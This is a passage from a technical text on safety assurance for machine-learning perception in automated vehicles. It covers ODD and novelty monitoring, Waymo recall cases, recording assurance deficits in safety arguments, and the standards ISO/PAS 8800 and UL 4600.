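4. If the car is outside the limit, the system refuses to start or carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place.

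*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) builds a safety argument for such a check on automated trucks. The argument needs separate claims that the truck classifies each condition correctly, that it recognises an exit from the ODD, and that the exit triggers the manoeuvre. Correct classification is easy to show for location but hard to show for heavy snowfall, because the truck must use its perception to detect the snow before it can determine whether that perception is reliable.

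Training a separate classifier for every condition is expensive, so Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested general vision-language models in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*. They collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs and weather conditions, and asked four models to name what each image showed. The best model recognised the main concept in 73% of images. They judge this too low for use in a vehicle but sufficient for checking routes in advance, where people can correct mistakes. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

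False alarms are also a problem. In a second test, on coarser categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.7% of the labelled elements, but 29% of its reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that an unnecessary fallback manoeuvre in dense traffic is itself a hazard.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) observes that the limits of a system's domain do not always match the limits of the data that matter to the model. Even perfect checks that a car is within its domain would therefore miss some unfamiliar inputs. For example, a car on a permitted street in permitted weather can still meet a parade float, which its model may not have been trained to recognize.

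### A monitor with readable rules

Engineers can also learn such limits from the detector's own failures. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, did this for YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, with images from the driving dataset BDD100K:

1. They ran the detector on 6,127 labelled images and recorded whether it missed an object in each.
2. They described each image by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality, including brightness and contrast.
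3. An algorithm grouped images with similar conditions into ten "dataclouds", each represented by a typical example.
4. For each datacloud, it learned a fuzzy rule that predicts whether the detector is reliable under such conditions. The rule is "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a datacloud to a greater or lesser degree.

Eight dataclouds indicated reliable detection and two did not. Salvi and colleagues turned this result into a written ODD that permits most conditions but excludes, for example, clear nights on city streets with very low brightness and contrast. An engineer can read and question such a rule much more easily than the internal values of a neural network. But the exclusion gives a single brightness value, 18.167, instead of a range, so it does not set a brightness limit. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one typical example may represent a datacloud poorly.

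They then tested the rules as an alarm on new images from the permitted conditions. A miss counted as hazardous if the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. The share of hazardous misses caught follows from the published figures for safety gain and remaining hazard:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
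| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor rarely interrupted the system, but it caught no hazardous misses. The neural network caught most of them by raising an alarm for more than three quarters of the images. Hazardous misses occurred in about 0.5% of images, or roughly a dozen cases, so all the percentages in the middle column are very uncertain. The comparison is also uneven because the monitors were apparently not all tested on the same images. Safety gain and remaining hazard should add to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%.

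Salvi and colleagues attribute the lack of a safety gain to the exclusions, which had already removed the worst conditions. This is only partly convincing, because the detector still missed at least one object in about 41% of the permitted images, and the fuzzy monitor flagged only 4% of those. The rules are therefore more useful for understanding a detector and drafting its ODD than for protecting a moving car. They also cover only the listed conditions, so the monitor would not flag a mattress on the road on a clear day.

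### Novelty detection

Novelty detectors look for inputs unlike the training data without a list of what might be different. The method that Czarnecki and Salay cite uses reconstruction error:

1. Developers train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the training images, without labels.
2. They measure the difference between original and rebuilt images on ordinary recordings held back from training.
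3. They set a threshold, for example one that 99% of these ordinary images stay below.
4. In operation, the software rebuilds each new image and flags it if the error exceeds the threshold.

This works if the autoencoder can rebuild only what was common in training, but in practice it may also rebuild simple unfamiliar objects well. Small objects can also go undetected because the error is averaged over the whole image. A box that covers 2,000 pixels of a two-megapixel image accounts for only 0.1% of the pixels in that average, so the image's overall error can look ordinary.

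Current methods usually score each pixel or laser point separately, and many train on artificial anomalies. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, cuts objects out of general photographs and pastes them into Cityscapes street scenes. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do something similar for lidar. They take a patch of road in an ordinary scan and raise some of its points in a smooth random pattern, which creates a lump of no particular class. For each known class the network has one output for the class and a second for its unknown counterpart. The novelty score of a point is

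S = w · log(Σ over all outputs of eᶠ / Σ over known outputs of eᶠ)

where f is the value of an output. The score rises when the outputs for unknown objects are large. The learned weight w corrects for the imbalance between classes, since a scan contains far more points on roads and buildings than on bicycles. Software then groups neighbouring points with high scores into objects.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark that Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. It has 70 lidar sequences with unexpected objects, 51 of them reserved for testing. In 68 of the 70, the researchers placed the objects on quiet roads themselves, including buckets, chairs and a surfboard. They chose objects that do not occur in the training data, and evaluate only those within 50 m that reflect at least five laser points. The test results, in per cent, were:

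| Method | False alarms at 95% detection (points) | Average precision (points) | Objects found | Reported objects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 82.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Low class scores (MaxLogit) | 81.5 | 1.0 | 26.1 | 1.1 |
| Training on unlabelled classes | 78.6 | 3.9 | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| Ensemble | 58.1 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 7.6 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 3.3 | 61.3 | 25.6 | 40 |

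The last column is calculated from the published object scores. Scored by point, the new method has more than ten times the average precision of the ensemble. Scored by object, it found no more objects than the simple MaxLogit method, but about 40% of the objects it reported were real, compared with about 1% for MaxLogit. It missed three quarters of the objects. An object normally counts as found only if the reported and labelled points overlap by more than half, so the method probably detected some of the missed objects but drew their boundaries badly, a weakness that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

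Even a 3.3% false-alarm rate is high, since a scan with 100,000 ordinary points would contain about 3,300 wrongly flagged ones. The share of correct reports would also be much lower on ordinary drives, because every test sequence contains an unexpected object.

The usual scores for bounding-box detectors can miss the most dangerous failure, which is ignoring an unknown object completely. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that these scores measure how well a method recognises that a reported box is wrong, so an unknown object with no box does not lower them.

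A learned novelty detector also needs its own training data and safety argument. For this reason, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural novelty detectors from its method, noting that such a detector would need another ODD.

### Counting novel inputs

Czarnecki and Salay propose to measure F7 by the frequency of novel inputs in operation. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is truly novel, and that a detector flags 95% of novel frames and 1% of ordinary ones. A million frames then divide up as follows:

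| | Frames | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

The detector flags 1.01% of frames, about a hundred times the true share of novel frames (0.01%), and only 0.94% of the frames it flags are novel. If novel frames became twice as common, the flagged share would rise only from 1.01% to 1.02%. At ten frames a second, the detector would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, too often for the car to slow down each time.

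If the team knows both error rates, it can correct the figure. With r for the flagged share, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the true share is

π = (r − f) / (d − f)

In this example, the formula gives (0.010094 − 0.01)/(0.95 − 0.01) = 0.0001, which is correct. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-alarm rate f causes a large error in the estimate. If f is really 1.1% and the team assumes 1%, the estimate is about twelve times the true share. To get within 20% of the true share, the team would have to know f to within about 0.002 percentage points, which would take about 95 million independent ordinary frames. The false-alarm rate probably also changes with the weather.

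Having people check a random sample of the flagged frames takes much less work. If they find 47 truly novel frames among 5,000 flagged ones, the estimate is 0.010094 × (47/5,000)/0.95, or one novel frame in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.3 per 10,000. This estimate no longer depends on the false-alarm rate, but it does depend on the detection rate. Checking unflagged frames at random would do little to verify that rate, because only five of about 990,000 are novel. The team can also test detection by placing unusual objects on a test track, but only objects that somebody has thought of.

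Counting encounters instead of frames would also help, since one mattress can fill thirty consecutive frames. A team could require three flags in a row. If errors were independent from frame to frame, this would cut false alarms to one in a million and still detect 86% of novel sequences. The real gain is smaller because an odd shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame will usually trigger another in the next.

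Even a corrected frequency does not measure danger, because the perception component may handle a novel object well. The team should therefore also record whether the component was wrong in each confirmed encounter. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a novelty detector by its false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01% for half the flags to be correct.

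### Robotaxis in freeway construction zones

A 2026 recall shows how hard it is to attribute a real failure to a cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes robotaxis that drove into freeway construction zones at speed. On 11 and 19 April, six vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents and decided on 8 June to recall the software of 3,871 vehicles. The filing mentions no crash.

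For Phoenix, Waymo writes that the vehicles "did not recognize" the closure signs, which suggests a perception error. The software may have failed to detect the signs, or it may have detected them without understanding that the ramp was closed. For the Bay Area, Waymo writes that the system wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, which would be a planning error, "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The field for the cause of the defect is blank.

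The remedy addresses both explanations. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction in advance. These changes make it likely that development had not prepared the system well enough for these zones, but Waymo does not state whether the training data lacked them (F2), the model had failed to learn from adequate data (F6), or the zones differed from those in the data (F7).

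An earlier recall is easier to classify because the fault lay in how the vehicles responded to water they had perceived. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo vehicles on faster roads might slow but not stop "in response to detecting" a flooded lane.

Problems on freeways continued after the June remedy. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the robotaxis from its freeways earlier that month. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

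### Measures before release

**Domain restriction** excludes situations that the team knows it has not covered. It can also be a stopgap after release. According to NHTSA, Waymo responded to the flooding problem by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. A restriction works only if the car or its operator can tell when it applies. An operator can exclude planned roadworks, which it can learn of in advance, but not a mattress that has fallen off a truck.

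Pilot driving with a trained safety driver reveals situations that nobody specified and gives a rough idea of how often new ones will still appear. If the team logs n encounters and s kinds of object or event have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of a kind not yet seen is about s/n (the Good–Turing estimate). With 12 such kinds in 20,000 encounters, the chance is about 0.06%. The estimate is valid only for streets and seasons like those of the pilot.

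The pilot should use production vehicles so that it can also reveal sensor mismatch. The team can compare each car's camera with its lidar or with surveyed landmarks, and repeat the check once the car is in service. Without these checks, a camera tilt of 0.2° could shift one car's distance estimates and go unnoticed, because every test on the development car would still look good.

**Staged expansion** limits how many people an unforeseen situation can affect. The team starts service in one district, reviews what the cars encountered there, and moves to the next only if the results meet a criterion set beforehand. The team must also be able to scale back service, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways but kept them running on local roads. However, rare situations may not appear in an early stage. For example, a district without a major building site provides no evidence about construction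 zones.

None of these measures stops drift, so the team has to label a new sample of recordings at regular intervals, repeat the tests on it, and retrain the detector if performance has fallen. Kläs also mentions combining models trained on data from different periods.

### Entry for the daylight detector

The entry for operational domain uncertainty uses the invented figures from the calculation above:

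| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | F7: the car meets people and objects that neither the specification nor the recordings include. |
| Measure | In pilot driving, the novelty detector flags 1.01% of frames. Reviewers confirm 47 of 5,000 flagged frames, which suggests one novel frame in 10,000. |
| Mitigation | The car stays in one mapped district and avoids planned roadworks. The team adds the confirmed cases to its data, retrains the detector and opens a second district only after a pilot there. |
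| What remains | The estimate assumes that the novelty detector flags 95% of novel frames, which the team has tested only with staged objects. It applies to one district in one season, so the team has to repeat it after each expansion and every six months. |
| Claim affected | The miss rate measured in testing also holds on the streets where the car drives. |

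## Recording residual gaps in the safety argument

Each entry for the daylight detector ends by naming the claim that the gap weakens, but a reviewer also needs to know how. About 40 pedestrians are probably still unmarked, which makes a test result less reliable. There is no rule for a person scooting along on a bicycle, so it is unclear what the test should have measured. Once the team has attached a residual gap to the exact point it weakens, it becomes an assurance deficit, which is a gap in knowledge that lowers confidence in the argument.

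### Separating safety from confidence

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) splits the safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, such as "the car stops for pedestrians in its path". The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument, such as how the team audited its test labels. When writers mix the two, they tend to include anything that might bear on safety, and the volume of material makes missing steps hard to spot.

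The two arguments connect at "assurance claim points", which sit on three kinds of assertion:

- **Asserted context:** the definitions and assumptions are appropriate and trustworthy. For example, the ODD description lists everyone who uses the road.
- **Asserted solution:** the evidence is sufficient for the claim. For example, a test on 10,000 pedestrians supports the stated miss rate.
- **Asserted inference:** the sub-claims, if true, are enough to establish the claim above them. For example, early detection and working brakes together mean that the car stops in time.

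At each point, the team has to show that the assertion has grounds, that it has looked for deficits, and that any remaining deficits are acceptable. For evidence, it has to do this separately for trustworthiness (whether the testers followed the procedure) and appropriateness (whether this kind of test can support this claim). Hawkins and colleagues find trustworthiness generally easier to argue.

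A team can accept a deficit if evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or if a false assertion would barely weaken the rest of the argument. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a word processor that might have corrupted the design document for an insulin pump. Nobody has reported such faults in the word processor, and tests of the finished pump would expose an error in the document, so the deficit is acceptable on both grounds.

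If neither ground holds, the team can change the design, restrict how the system operates, add an independent line of evidence to the safety argument, or collect more evidence for the confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues concede that no team can close every deficit, and say the effort put into each should reflect its risk. They also recommend checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit, since one error could then defeat all of them.

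### The safety contract and the assurance gap

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd apply these attachment points to learned components. They trace doubts about a component to three dimensions: the input space and task (how varied the road is and how hard the task is), the data (how accurately and completely the recordings capture the road), and the model.

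Their formal starting point is a safety contract:

for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

A stands for the assumptions about the ODD and the rest of the vehicle, M(i) for the model's output, and G for the guarantees, such as locating hazardous objects to within 20 cm. No realistic detector meets the guarantees for every input, so the contract has a probabilistic form:

P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC

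Here each input is weighted by how often it occurs in the ODD. AC is the acceptance criterion, for example 98% if the component is allowed to fail in 2% of cases.

A team can only estimate this probability from test samples, and it usually has to replace the guarantees with properties it can measure. In an example from Burton's slides on the paper, the guarantee is that, within any sequence of N images, the component detects each pedestrian in the critical range well enough to avoid a collision. A miss rate per image is only a substitute for this guarantee. At the same miss rate, a detector may satisfy the guarantee if its misses are scattered over many people, but violates it if it misses a few people for whole sequences.

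Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap. In the earlier example with too few night recordings, testing estimated a failure rate of 1.45%, but the actual rate on the road was 4.6%, a gap of 3.15 percentage points. A real team does not know the actual rate, so it has to argue that the gap is small.

That argument has a top claim, G1, that the component fulfils the contract, and five claims beneath it. The last column adds the influence factors that most directly weaken each claim:

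| Claim | What the team has to show | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| G2 Specification | The input space, the safety requirements and the model's known limits are defined well enough. | F1, F3 |
| G3 Data | The training and test data represent the input space, and their labels are accurate. | F2, F5 |
| G4 Design | The chosen model can meet the requirements, and other parts of the system catch its known errors. | F6 |
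| G5 Evaluation | Tests show that the model meets the requirements. | F6 |
| G6 Operation | The operator can detect and resolve problems that emerge after release. | F7 |

Sensor properties (F4) appear to have no claim of their own because Burton and Herd treat the quality of sensor readings as an assumption attached to G1. If that assumption is wrong, all five claims may hold for the assumed sensor quality but not for the car's actual camera.

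Under G6, the team also has to show that an update to the model has not made another property unacceptably worse.

### How much the team does not know

Burton and Herd grade doubts on two scales. The first is a hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow, which distinguishes what the doubt is about. The test on 60 wheelchair users raises doubts at all four levels:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
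|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because the world itself varies | Whether the detector finds the next wheelchair user |
| 2 | The probability, given the evidence | Sixty cases without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 4.9%. |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The 60 may not resemble the wheelchair users on the car's route. |
| 4 | How the underlying situation is structured | The team may not know what makes a wheelchair user hard to detect. |

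A team can use statistics to express doubts at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, it may still be able to use subjective probabilities, but at level 4 it has to rely largely on qualitative judgement.

The other scale, from Bradley and Drechsler, describes how difficult a judgement is. Under certainty, the team has full knowledge. Under mild uncertainty, it has enough information for a precise judgement, such as a correct probability. Under severe uncertainty, it can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and under ignorance it has too little information to make any.

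The severity grade describes how uncertain the team is about a gap, not how dangerous the gap is. If a large, representative test shows that the detector misses 20% of wheelchair users, the team's uncertainty is mild, but the detector is unfit for use. A gap graded severe can also be harmless.

Burton and Herd define a high-confidence argument as one whose assertions involve only mild uncertainty at each of the four levels. This standard will be hard to meet at level 4 for camera perception on open city streets. Burton and Herd cite earlier work that produced a convincing argument for a simple learned function, because its developers could determine properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. For harder tasks, they propose restricting the conditions of use and relaxing the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

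### Two gaps in pedestrian recognition

Burton and Herd try the method on a neural network that recognises pedestrians. One row of their analysis covers the claim, within G2, that the input space is sufficiently well defined. The team might support this claim with a standard vocabulary for road scenes, a list of known triggering conditions and observations from real roads. The vocabulary can describe pedestrians only qualitatively, so nobody can calculate how much it leaves out. Burton and Herd grade the uncertainty as severe and possibly as ignorance, at level 4.

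They suggest three improvements: require the component to detect all obstacles, make more restrictive assumptions about the environment, and keep collecting observations after release. Restricting the environment has the most predictable effect. On a fenced motorway, a vague definition of a pedestrian affects far fewer encounters than outside a school.

Their paper attaches this gap to a solution, whereas Burton's slides treat consensus on what constitutes a pedestrian as context. Either choice is defensible, because the definition is both evidence that the team understands the road and an assumption behind every later test. In practice, the team can attach the gap to the context if closing it would require rewriting the definition, and to the solution if closing it would require collecting more observations.

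Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the development data, belongs to G4. Burton and Herd find problems at all three attachment points:

- **Context:** the team cannot say exactly which inputs are out of distribution, because that depends on the incomplete definition of the input space in G2.
- **Solution:** evidence that the detector works is weak, because such inputs are rare and poorly defined. Dedicated tests with synthetic or altered images can help.
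- **Inference:** the team does not know how much unfamiliar inputs contribute to the overall failure rate, so even an excellent detector might prevent few failures. Burton and Herd recommend targeted experiments on how often such inputs occur and how often they cause errors.

Suppose the daylight detector's team stages 200 unusual objects on a test track and the novelty detector flags 190 of them. The detection rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 91% to 98%, so the uncertainty at level 2 is mild. At level 3 it is severe, because the team chose the objects and the interval does not show whether they resemble the ones on the road.

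### The daylight detector's gaps in one table

The table below links the eight entries for the daylight detector to the safety argument. The triggers are invented but specific enough for someone to notice when they occur.

| Entry | Claim weakened | Attachment point | Severity | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Pushed bicycles | G2: the specification covers everyone on foot. | Context | Severe, level 4: nobody can list every borderline case. | A labeller flags a person whom no rule covers. |
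| F1 Wheelchair users | G5: the detector meets the limit for this group. | Solution | Mild, level 2 | The detector misses a wheelchair user in a test or in service. |
| F2 Children in low sun | G3: the data represent the domain. | Solution | Severe, level 3: 410 combinations have no example. | The team plans to drive in a combination without examples. |
| F3 Partly hidden pedestrians | G2: the known limits allow the rest of the car to compensate. | Inference | Severe, level 3: nobody has counted how often people step out too close to the car. | The car brakes hard beside parked vehicles. |
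| F4 Camera tilt | G1: the sensors deliver data of the specified quality. | Context | Severe, level 3: the team has measured only the development car. | A workshop replaces a windscreen or camera mounting. |
| F5 Unmarked pedestrians | G3: the labels are accurate. | Solution | Mild, level 2 | An audit of a tenth of the recordings finds more than eight unmarked pedestrians. |
| F6 People under umbrellas | G4: the design has reduced the model's weaknesses. | Inference | Severe, level 4: all five networks may share a weakness. | The team retrains the detector. |
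| F7 Unfamiliar objects | G6: measures in operation catch what development missed. | Solution | Severe, level 3: the team has tested only staged objects. | The car enters a new district, or six months pass. |

Each entry's grade reflects the doubt that matters most for it. The wheelchair entry is graded mild because its main problem is a small sample, although the same sample of 60 people also gives reason for doubt at level 3. A team that finds the level 3 doubt more serious should change the grade.

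### Accepting a gap, narrowing the domain, blocking release

Suppose the team permits a miss rate of 5% (an invented and very lax figure), both overall and for each group it lists. It can then accept the entry on unmarked pedestrians. After the second labelling, the detector misses 350 of 10,110 annotated pedestrians, or 3.5%. The true rate would exceed 5% only if the detector also missed at least 164 pedestrians who are still unmarked. The audit put the original number of unmarked pedestrians at no more than 247, and the team has since found 110 of them, which leaves at most 137. Even if the detector missed all 137, its miss rate would be 4.8%.

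The argument therefore holds despite this deficit, but only by a thin margin. At the upper end of the range, the margin would disappear if the auditors had themselves missed a tenth of the unmarked pedestrians. The trigger is as low as eight because nine finds in a tenth of the recordings would be compatible with about 171 in the whole set.

The entry on children in low sun calls for a narrower domain. The detector found all 60 test children, which supports a limit of 4.9% on the miss rate. But suppose the team recorded them on dry mornings, and "child, low sun, wet road" is among the 410 combinations without an example. A wet road reflects low sun into the camera, so evidence against the claim may well exist. The consequences of an error are also grave, so neither ground for accepting the gap holds.

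The team therefore bars the car from driving on wet roads while the sun is less than 15° above the horizon. The car can work out the sun's height from the time and its position, and it can stop for any rain without judging the glare. In Hamburg, where the midwinter sun rises only to about 13°, this restriction would keep the car off wet roads all day for about six weeks, so the team has a strong reason to record the missing scenes.

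Uncertainty about camera tilt blocks the car's release. A tilt of 0.2° can make a pedestrian appear farther away than they are, so the car begins to brake at an estimated distance of 33 m when the person is less than 31 m ahead. On a wet road at 40 km/h, the car would still be travelling at about 12 km/h when it reached them. The team has measured tilt only on the development car, so it does not know whether tilts in production cars stay within 0.2°. The problem could occur on any street, and the team cannot choose a safe speed or braking margin without knowing how large the tilt can be.

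A design change narrows this gap. Every morning at the depot, each car checks its camera's tilt against surveyed landmarks and does not start if the tilt exceeds 0.05°, which limits the distance error at 33 m to about 0.6 m. The entry stays in the table because the mounting could still slip during the day.

### From a recorded gap to a field indicator

Some gaps can be closed only during operation. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn them into quantities that can be monitored across a fleet. Its example is an assistant that guides an automated car through construction zones.

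Experts first rate each of the lowest claims in the argument twice on a scale from 0 to 1. The "decision" runs from rejection to acceptance, and the "confidence" expresses how much information supports that decision. Two formulas convert the ratings into the terms of Dempster–Shafer theory, which, unlike ordinary probability, can leave part of the total assigned to neither truth nor falsehood:

belief = (confidence − 1)/2 + decision

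disbelief = (confidence + 1)/2 − decision

The uncertainty is the unassigned remainder. If the ratings would produce a negative value, as they would for the third claim below, the method adjusts the decision.

| Claim | Decision | Confidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects objects early enough to avoid a collision. | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The controller produces suitable references for planning. | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
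| The controller finds an optimal solution. | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The steering and speed variables are well defined. | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The developers have analysed varying road conditions. | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The next step is to combine these values for the top claim, safe passage through construction zones. The top claim needs all five sub-claims to hold, so belief in it is the product of their beliefs, 0.017. Disbelief is 0.55 and uncertainty 0.44. The 0.017 is not the probability that the car is safe, because the product shrinks as an argument gains sub-claims, even well-supported ones. Ten sub-claims with a belief of 0.9 each would give only 0.35.

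Laxman and colleagues then examine every lowest-level claim whose uncertainty exceeds 0.2. With these formulas, uncertainty is 1 minus the stated confidence, so the selection depends only on the experts' ratings and not on the calculation up to the top claim.

For the selected claims, the team looks for defeaters, which are explicit reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, an undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, and an undercutting defeater casts doubt on the step from evidence to conclusion. Undermining defeaters correspond closely to doubts about an asserted solution, and undercutting defeaters to doubts about an asserted inference. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) takes a similar approach using Assurance 2.0, a method that makes defeaters a regular part of the argument.

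The team answers each defeater with new evidence or a new claim, or records it as a residual doubt. In the example, one defeater is that the developers may not have identified every road situation. The team answers it with a new claim that the developers have identified them all, which nobody can establish before release. For such claims, Laxman and colleagues define a safety performance indicator, a metric with a threshold that tests a claim against field data. One indicator applies directly to early detection. It measures how often the car first detects an object with too little time left before a collision, and this rate must stay below a set value.

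The example gives no numbers for the thresholds, and no field data have been collected yet. It also includes no recalculation of belief in the top claim after the defeaters are answered. It shows how to find candidates for monitoring, but the benefit in operation remains untested.

For the daylight detector, the entry on partly hidden pedestrians could have an indicator based on late detections, where a pedestrian in the car's path is already closer than its stopping distance when first detected. The indicator would claim that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Four late detections in the first 1,000 encounters would be strong evidence against the claim. By the earlier formula, supporting it would take almost 3,000 independent encounters without a late detection.

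This indicator omits pedestrians the car never detects, so the team also has to search a random sample of recordings for them.

### Causal models of the operating conditions

The table of gaps lists triggers separately, but one change on the road can affect several entries. Low sun makes pedestrians harder to detect, harder to label and perhaps harder for the novelty detector to assess. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) organised safety evidence around causes and divided it into four categories. In 2026, a group at the University of York extended the causal approach to the operating conditions.

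In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model covers conditions inside and outside the system and combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal links. It is meant to be readable by engineers and checkable by software. Zou et al. want to use it to trace hazards, derive requirements, monitor the system in operation, and reduce the difference between what developers intend and what they specify.

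Modelling causes is useful because correlations can mislead when conditions change. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, contrasts knowing that poor visibility accompanies more collisions with knowing how safety changes when visibility itself deteriorates. Suppose human drivers slow down in fog and therefore hit few pedestrians there. A model that learned only this correlation could rate fog as safe, even for an automated car that keeps its speed. A causal model with separate links from fog to detection distance and from speed to stopping distance would avoid this error.

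With such a model, the team could trace the links from "low sun" to every claim that depends on it and review those claims together. The proposal's examples cover hazard analysis and requirements for automated driving, but they do not show that it makes a real safety case more accurate. A causal model can also omit a cause, just as the list made by Adee's experts omitted traffic density.

### What the standards ask for

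ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on assurance arguments, which covers the context of the argument, categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, the evaluation of the argument, and the resulting work products (the documents and other outputs that a project keeps). The next clause covers deriving safety requirements, including requirements to manage uncertainty, and refining the definition of the input space. The definition of a pedestrian therefore belongs in the records for the input space, and a table of graded gaps fits in the evaluation of the argument.

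BSI, the British standards body, has worked through a use case for ISO/PAS 8800. The use case sets out work products for the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, and a process for iteratively refining those requirements and the input space. A team needs to keep earlier versions of its record of residual gaps, because a gap graded against an older definition of the domain may no longer be linked to the right claim.

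ISO/PAS 8800 excludes the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle, though teams can use it as a reference where no domain-specific guidance exists. An automatic labeller running in a data centre seems to fall under this exclusion. Its labels still support the claim about data, so the team should record the labeller's weaknesses as deficits in that evidence.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the US safety organisation UL, is built around the safety case. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard's topics include risk analysis, testing, data integrity, validation of the autonomous functions, metrics and the whole life cycle. Laxman and colleagues consider safety performance indicators essential for complying with UL 4600.

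UL sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. According to the scope text in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the requirements are necessary but may not be sufficient, and design teams are expected to extend the standard's lists of prompts for their own operational design domain. A team that answers every prompt may therefore still have to give its own reasons why a particular gap is tolerable.

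### Subjective grades and paperwork

The grades can be criticised as subjective. Two competent engineers could disagree on whether a doubt is mild or severe, and even Burton and Herd's paper and Burton's slides attach the definition of a pedestrian to different points. Using numbers instead does not remove the problem. In the construction-zone example, two claims were not examined further because their uncertainty was exactly 0.2, which did not exceed the threshold. Both would have exceeded it if the experts had been 0.75 confident instead of 0.8. Burton and Herd make the same criticism of quantitative confidence methods in general, which depend on reliable input values that have to come from judgement.

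A safety case without grades still relies on the same judgements, but nobody can inspect them. When a grade is written down with a reason, a second reviewer can dispute it. Two reviewers can also grade the table independently, and if the decision changes when one grade moves by a single step, the team should get more evidence before relying on it. This is a good argument for coarse grades with written reasons, but a much weaker one for a belief of 0.017, which is more precise than the underlying opinions can support.

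A more serious worry is that a developer under pressure to release could record a gap, grade it, give it a trigger and then do no work to close it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases as a paperwork exercise among the weaknesses of current practice. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) observes that proponents have justified safety cases with explicit theory and plausible common-sense arguments. A comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases would be more convincing than either.

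Hawkins proposes improving the process instead of the notation, by having teams look for ways the system may be unsafe. For the log, this means that teams open entries while the design can still change, and someone other than the developers decides which to accept. Each accepted entry also needs an expiry date, after which the permission to operate lapses unless the team renews it with current evidence. These rules still depend on the company's willingness to enforce them even when they delay its schedule. An outside reviewer can at least check whether any entry has ever delayed a release or led the company to stop operating on a street. If none has, the company is probably keeping the log only as a formality.

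## From frame-level misses to a bound on crashes

Detector tests measure a miss rate, but limits for the whole vehicle are set on crashes. Salay and colleagues found that earlier safety cases had no argument connecting the two. One published template for autonomous vehicles includes sample claims that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template has no explanation of how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

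Their own 2021 template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), connects such claims through a chain of probabilities. It assumes that every other part of the car works as designed, so the result covers only crashes caused by misperceptions.

### Hazardous misperception patterns

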